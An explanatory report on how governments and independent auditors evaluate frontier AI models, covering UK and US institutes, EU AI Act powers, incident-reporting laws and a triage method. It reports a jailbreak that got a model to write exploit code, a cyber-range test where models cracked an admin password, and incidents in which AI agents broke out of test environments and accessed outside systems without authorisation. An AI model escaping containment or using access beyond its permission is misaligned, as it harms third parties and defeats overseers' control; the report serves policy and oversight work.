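# Government safety evaluations of frontier AI models and the role of independent auditors

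## What a government evaluation is and who carries it out

A government safety evaluation of an AI model is a test that a public body runs or requests to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards prevent people from using it dangerously. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments began building the capacity for this work in 2023. By December 2026, Britain and the United States each had a public institute that tested models, mostly with the developers' consent, and the European Union had an office with legal powers over the developers.

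A case from June 2026 includes most of the usual steps. The American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing unit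 in the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Most of this is the company's own account, including the statement that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the government side, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

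A report, in the broad sense, is any document or disclosure that brings a possible danger to a government's notice. Amazon's finding was one, and a developer's own safety report, an incident notice, a whistleblower's complaint and an expert's alert also count. A further evaluation is testing that a government requests or conducts because a report left a safety question open, as with CAISI's work on Fable 5. In June the government restricted the model before testing it, the reverse of the expected order, so the test bore on whether to lift the restriction.

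Many evaluations start without any report. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Three ways to arrange a test

A government can run the tests itself. Officials then choose the questions, see the raw results and can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations. CAISI's agreements with developers, for example, allow testing in classified environments. Private firms may still help. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of its own that used a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that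 the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network.

A government can instead ask or order the developer to have the model tested. The developer runs the tests itself or brings in an external evaluator, a person or organisation outside the company, and the government receives the results. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on this arrangement. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that providers of the most capable models must conduct adversarial tests and risk assessments and document what they find. This spares the government most of the work, but the developer usually picks the evaluator and decides how much the evaluator may see.

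The remaining option is for the government to appoint an outside evaluator to act on its behalf, as the AI Act allows the European Commission to do. The evaluator then answers to the authority that appointed it, and the developer has no say in the choice. But the authority has to find a competent evaluator who is free to take the job, and Christoph says there are few qualified evaluators.

### Evaluations, audits, inspections and investigations

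People often use the terms "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely. Suppose a company claims that its classifier blocks 99% of attempts to get help with hacking. An evaluator would attack the classifier and count how many attempts get through. An independent auditor, an outside body that checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, would check whether the company measured that figure as its own safety policy prescribes, and on the version of the model it released. The auditor may also test the model, but can do much of the work using records and interviews.

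In an inspection, officials use a legal power to enter premises or examine systems and files, looking for breaches of a legal duty. An incident investigation begins after something has happened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human prompting, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An investigator would want to know which system acted, on whose instructions, and why nobody stopped it, which a general test of the model's abilities would not show.

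The distinctions matter because a developer can do well under one kind of scrutiny and badly under another. A company that follows a weak safety policy may pass an audit while selling a dangerous model, and a model can pass an evaluation even though the company's security records are badly kept.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

One of the two kinds of evaluation, the capability test, measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. NIST says developers frequently supply CAISI with such models.

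UK AISI's December 2026 test was of this kind. The institute disabled the safeguards on three OpenAI models and gave each a machine on the simulated network, but no login credentials for the company's systems. Each model had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the research department. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

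That result is striking but limited. No human defenders watched the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test also doesn't show how much help ordinary customers could get, because the safeguards apply to them. However, UK AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. Evaluators use tools, prompting, time and computing power to get a model to show its full ability in a test. They call this elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is.

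A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model prevent harmful use. Testers act like people trying to misuse the model and look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the protections. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock one specific behaviour from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours and are its greatest concern.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the difference between capability tests and safeguard tests because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general release and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A capability test with the safeguards off should therefore produce much the same result for both, while a safeguard test of Fable 5 provides little information about Mythos 5. An official needs both kinds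 of result to judge a report like Amazon's, because the seriousness of a bypass depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic based its defence on this point, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

### The main bodies

UK AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and works with developers by agreement. It sometimes tests models jointly with CAISI. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

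CAISI is the American government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI. As of 8 November 2026 it had no permanent director, the Associated Press reported, and its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency and also helps protect government networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, it leads work on a classified process for deciding which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a secret threshold for advanced cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this role.

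The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It most closely scrutinizes models with systemic risk, the Act's legal category for the most capable models, whose providers have extra safety duties. Its enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

Outside government, a few specialist organisations do much of the testing. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them or pursue hidden aims. Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks and how well their defences resist attack. These organisations generally depend on developers for access. The most extensive form of access is embedded evaluation,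 in which outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

The public institutes date from November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in a statement on testing. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join this one. Under the statement, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reproduces, developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place before and after a model's release. They promised to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", but the statement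 gave nobody the power to compel a test. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States set up its own the same year.

Washington had taken a firmer step a few days earlier. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Secretary to require regular information from companies developing powerful models with both civilian and military uses. They had to disclose:

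- their training activities, and how they protected them against attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the holders secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or replicate itself. An interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The AI Act's comparable threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the general American one.

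The reporting rules imposed a duty to disclose but did not provide for government testers. Under the interim terms, a company that had run no tests had no results to hand over. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CIO Dive reported in 2026 that his administration had called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and hostile to innovation.

The institutes continued under new names after the order ended. On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which suggests the new name mostly described priorities it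 already had.

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, a change announced in sharper language. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. CAISI's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. It kept its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that its core function had stayed largely the same.

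By November 2026 the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced draft guidance on 24 November, uses the new name, but most records of the unit's work use the name CAISI.

### Why governments test, and why developers cooperate

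Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued for outside testing at Bletchley. He said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that only the companies had tested new models until then, and that the public should not rely on them to "mark their own homework". A developer loses money when a bad result delays a release, and it has much freedom to choose which tests to run and how to describe them.

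Even an unbiased company would lack the classified knowledge that some tests need, and it normally cannot examine a rival's unreleased model. A public body can run the same test on competing models and compare the results. Hiring external evaluators does not fully solve the problem because, as the Associated Press points out, the big developers can limit those evaluators' access and stop using them. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also being encouraged to build or buy their own evaluations.

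Developers have backed government testing since Bletchley, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both welcomed the British institute. They argue for voluntary testing on largely practical grounds. Evaluators need things that only the developer has, such as a version of the model without safeguards and engineers who know how it behaves. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic offered American officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. A voluntary agreement can also be updated quickly as models change, and it lets a company fix a problem before release. Time is also a large part of the developers' argument. Technology executives objected to a review of up to 90 days in an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409, and the final order set a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

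The weakness of voluntary evaluation is that developers can refuse it. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks. In the same post that set out its offers to the government, Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

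## Deciding whether a report calls for a further evaluation

Before a government asks for a test, an official has to judge whether the report warrants one. Some reports contain enough evidence to act on at once. Others are too vague to test, or describe a problem that no test of the model would settle. The decision depends largely on who wrote the report and what they had access to.

### What officials can learn from each kind of report

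Developers' own safety reports, often called system cards, arrive most regularly, usually when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets minimum contents for reports from companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

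A system card shows which dangers the company looked for and what it found. An official can learn much less from it about dangers the company never tested for, and a summary may not show how hard the testers tried. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for more disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must describe the access and resources that evaluators had. It must also include any available reports from external evaluators, or justify having used none.

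An incident notice is evidence that something has already happened, but the first version usually gives little detail. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The EU's initial report also covers the harm, the chain of events, and the model's part in them. The root cause analysis can come later, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to run a further evaluation before anyone knows why the model failed.

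Findings from outside researchers are often the easiest to test, because the researchers can share their exact prompts and the model's answers. But they usually have access only to the public product, so they can't tell whether the company's monitoring would have caught a real attacker, or what the model could do without its safeguards. In both California and New York, the responsible state office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, including outside researchers.

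A whistleblower may know of a test result that the company left out of its system card. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to open a dedicated whistleblower channel because they considered existing protections limited. A complaint may reflect one person's partial view of the company. An official who asks the company for a particular document may also expose the person who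 mentioned it. Records and interviews are often a better first step than a test.

The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise on systemic risks and evaluation methods, as The Brussels Times reported. The panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, which may lead the Commission to use its legal powers. Independent experts can compare models from several companies and notice a pattern that no single developer would report. But their alert is a judgement, so the official deciding whether to call for a further evaluation needs to know what evidence they saw.

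### Who must report an incident, and by when

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

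- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

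This definition leaves out a lot. A theft of a model's weights doesn't by itself trigger the duty if nobody is hurt, and a jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it, like the one Amazon reported, doesn't trigger it either.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
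| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Both state laws | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
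| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Same |

The European reporting deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks.

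The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But the duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the Act itself, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) points out. The Act has separate reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical or hiring products. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists these as two, ten and 15 days, so they are easy to confuse with the Code's. Christoph observed in February 2026 that the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified.

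Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million face civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York, where it rises to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials could use these summaries to learn early about models that have not been released to the public.

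A report may not reach the people who can test the model. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office may pass them to other public bodies, but neither has to send them to CAISI. In California, whistleblowers' complaints go to the Attorney General, so two state offices could each hold part of the evidence about the same model.

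The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill, would send reports directly to the department that houses CAISI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill as introduced on 25 August, so its duties were only proposals at that date.

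The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Secretary designate the models it covers. Developers would have seven days to report, and the Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so a company that found its model could greatly speed up attacks on critical infrastructure would have to report this even if no attack had occurred. It also covers near misses in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented harm. It mostly excludes behaviour that appears solely in tests designed to provoke it.

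To encourage candour, the bill would bar governments from using the reports to regulate the developer or bring enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger, so a report could lead to a further evaluation. However, it might be hard to distinguish preventing a danger from regulating the developer.

### A triage procedure

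None of these rules specifies when an official should order a test. A workable procedure is to ask five questions, starting with those that take the least effort to answer.

1. **Is the claim specific and reproducible?** A good report gives the model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the full answers. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a jailbreak that worked once in 200 attempts is a different problem from one that works every time. If details are missing, the official should ask for them before booking a test. If only the developer could reproduce the result, the official can ask for its records.

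2. **Does the problem concern this model or all comparable models?** Running the same prompts on several models, including older ones, often answers this in a day or two. If they all behave the same way, restricting one of them will achieve little, and a joint test or a warning to potential victims may be more useful. The problem may still be serious. Under the EU Code, an incident or near miss involving a similar model can be a reason for a company to update its own Model Report.

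3. **How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?** A company can often fix a faulty classifier on a model it hosts within days or weeks, but nobody can recall stolen weights once copies have spread. The Code treats a harm as hard to reverse if repairing it would take extraordinary effort, resources or time. An official should be willing to test on weaker evidence when the harm would be of this kind.

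4. **Could a test change the decision?** The official should write down, before the test, what the government would do after a positive result and after a negative one. If the answers are the same, the test will use up time without helping the decision. It may still be worth running to help the developer find a fix, but then the developer could run it.

5. **Can interim measures wait for the result?** If harm could come within a day, a two-week test is too slow and protection has to come first. The developer might block one type of request, switch off a tool or limit the model to vetted users. Any such measure needs an end date, or it can become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues for a similar limit on American pre-release reviews, with release as the default when time runs out unless the government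 invokes a defined legal power.

An official might close a vague report about a minor harm after the first question, but an equally vague whistleblower report of stolen model weights could still deserve urgent work because of the answer to the third question.

### How much a test result should change the decision

The fourth question is easier to answer with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a reported flaw is serious. This starting estimate is called the prior. Suppose also that the available test detects 80% of serious flaws but wrongly flags 10% of those that aren't serious.

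Out of 1,000 such reports, 300 would concern serious flaws and 700 would not. The test would flag 240 of the serious ones and 70 of the others, so 240 of the 310 positive results would be right:

P(serious, given a positive result) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

The other 690 results would be negative, and 60 of them would be serious flaws that the test had missed:

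P(serious, given a negative result) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%

Whether a further evaluation is worth running depends on how likely a serious flaw must be before the government would restrict the model. If a needless restriction does harm C and leaving a serious flaw in place does harm M, restriction makes sense when the probability of a serious flaw is above C / (C + M). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally harmful, and 20% if missing a serious flaw is four times as harmful as a needless restriction.

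| Threshold for restricting the model | With no test (30%) | After a positive result (77%) | After a negative result (9%) | Could the test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | No |
| 20% | Restrict | Restrict | Don't restrict | Yes, if negative |
| 50% | Don't restrict | Restrict | Don't restrict | Yes, if positive |
| 90% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | No |

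At the 5% threshold, where a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, even a negative result leaves too much risk, so the government should restrict the model anyway or find a better test. At the 90% threshold, a positive result isn't strong enough evidence to justify the restriction.

The figures depend on the quality of the test. If poor elicitation means the test detects only 40% of serious flaws, a negative result lowers the probability to about 22% instead of 9%. An official with a 20% threshold could then no longer lift a restriction based on that result. The prior matters just as much. If a vague report has only a 5% chance of being right, a positive result on the original test raises that to about 30%, so the report is still more likely to be wrong than right.

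Repeating the test can help, but only if the second test has different weaknesses. Two independent positive results would raise the original 30% to about 96%. If both teams use the same prompts and tools, they will probably miss the same flaws, so the second result adds little.

Officials will rarely know these percentages precisely, but they can try a few plausible values. If the decision stays the same for all of them, the exact numbers don't matter.

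### Testing too much and missing the serious report

An office that tests too much will have a growing queue in which urgent reports wait behind trivial ones, and few of its results will change a decision. Developers who cooperate voluntarily may also become less willing to lend engineers and early versions of their models. An office can spot over-testing by recording how long each report waited and what the government did differently because of the test.

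Restricting a model too readily is a related mistake, and outsiders notice it much sooner. De Mooy writes that during the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier.

Reporting deadlines affect how many false alarms an office receives. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the state's 72-hour limit as stronger protection than California's 15 days. The shorter limit lets officials act earlier, but a company that must report on a reasonable belief within three days will sometimes be wrong, and will often know little about the cause. Unless New York's office asks good follow-up questions, it will either test too much or ignore early notices.

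A wrongly closed report is hard to spot because it looks like any other closed report. An office may discover the mistake only when an incident matches an old warning, a second researcher reports the same flaw, or another country's institute finds it. The office can look for such mistakes earlier by testing a small random sample of closed reports and by reopening related ones after a near miss.

The official statistics will help only a little, because they won't include warnings from the public that nobody reviewed. From January 2027, California must publish each year anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents its office has reviewed, and New York must do the same from January 2028. In February 2026, Christoph found that AI had no system comparable to those in aviation and drug safety, where incident databases lead to changes in the tests.

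## Requiring an evaluation by law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to order a developer to give testers access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as one of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

Before that date the AI Office could request access to models but could not require it. The Next Web reported in July that the office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had promised that complying with information requests and, where necessary, giving access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe.

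### From an alert to a request for documents

Article 90 of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything, and the Commission can also act without one.

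Other warnings may come from staff or from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies have a right to complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure whistleblower tool, which the experts behind the Code's safety chapter had wanted.

The next step is usually a request under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, this covers the provider's evaluations, its work to reduce the risks, its incident records and its cybersecurity. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines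 for a false or incomplete answer.

### The Commission's own evaluation

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model for either of two purposes, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate Union-level risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The wording on systemic risk doesn't require an alert or an earlier request for documents, so in an urgent case the AI Office could apparently go straight to testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

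The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and procedures before it asks for access, but the provider has no right to insist on one. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

The Act itself says little about what access means. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may ask for:

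- access through an API, or the access that the provider uses internally;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

Access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees, which could be a legal basis for embedded evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which matters for tests of AI agents because they may need many long runs.

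Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention safeguards here. But a classifier that blocks hacking requests would ruin a test of the model's hacking ability, so the Commission has a good argument for demanding a version without the classifier.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions could train its next model to answer them correctly.

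When the Commission appoints independent experts to test on its behalf, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest. It may use the responses to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through ordinary public procurement. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission has to consider, among other things, their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

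### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

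A provider that ignores one of these measures, which the Act calls "requests", risks a fine under Article 101. A provider can also be fined for breaching its duties under the Act, failing to answer an information request, answering it misleadingly or refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

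Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must issue the fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Opening proceedings is separate from opening an evaluation, though press reports often call both an investigation. Under the implementing regulation, proceedings are the formal process that can end in a fine. The Commission may request documents, test the model or request measures before opening proceedings, and it may open proceedings without having tested the model.

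It can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it must make a prima facie finding (one based on an initial view of the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office first requested information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the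 requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

Lawyers have also described the requests differently, but the requests were binding. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers models, providers "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law a company may decline to answer a simple request, and Mondaq says the same is true of simple requests about certain AI systems under the AI Act, but Article 91 has no voluntary version.

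More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, though accounts differ slightly on who got which questions. Mondaq says developers of some of the most advanced models received questions on safety and security, while more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data received questions on copyright and training data. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

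The Commission did not name the recipients in August. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* added Google.

The safety questions covered three topics:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from a speech by Virkkunen.
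- **External evaluation.** Companies had to describe the access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring.** The Commission asked how companies watch the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen later told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). That goes further than the Code of Practice, which lets a company justify not having used any. The market for external evaluators will depend a good deal on whether the Commission keeps to her stricter reading.

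The requests followed two incidents that became public in July. AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient.

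On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's November date is safer because she gave her account three days after the letters were sent. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November, but no other outlet has confirmed that date.

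No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. If the spokesperson was right, no evaluation of either company's models was under way at that date. The evidence about other companies is weaker because the AI Office could begin an evaluation without announcing it.

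Supporters of the Act had hoped the Commission would use its powers quickly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. After four months, the Commission had put questions to those companies but had not publicly used its power to test.

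### Does the Act reach a model before release?

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the Commission has no case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the affair as a question of whether the law covers models that escape a test.

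According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the exemption for testing ends when containment fails. This suits the regulator but is hard to find in the Act, which ties the exemption to a model's release.

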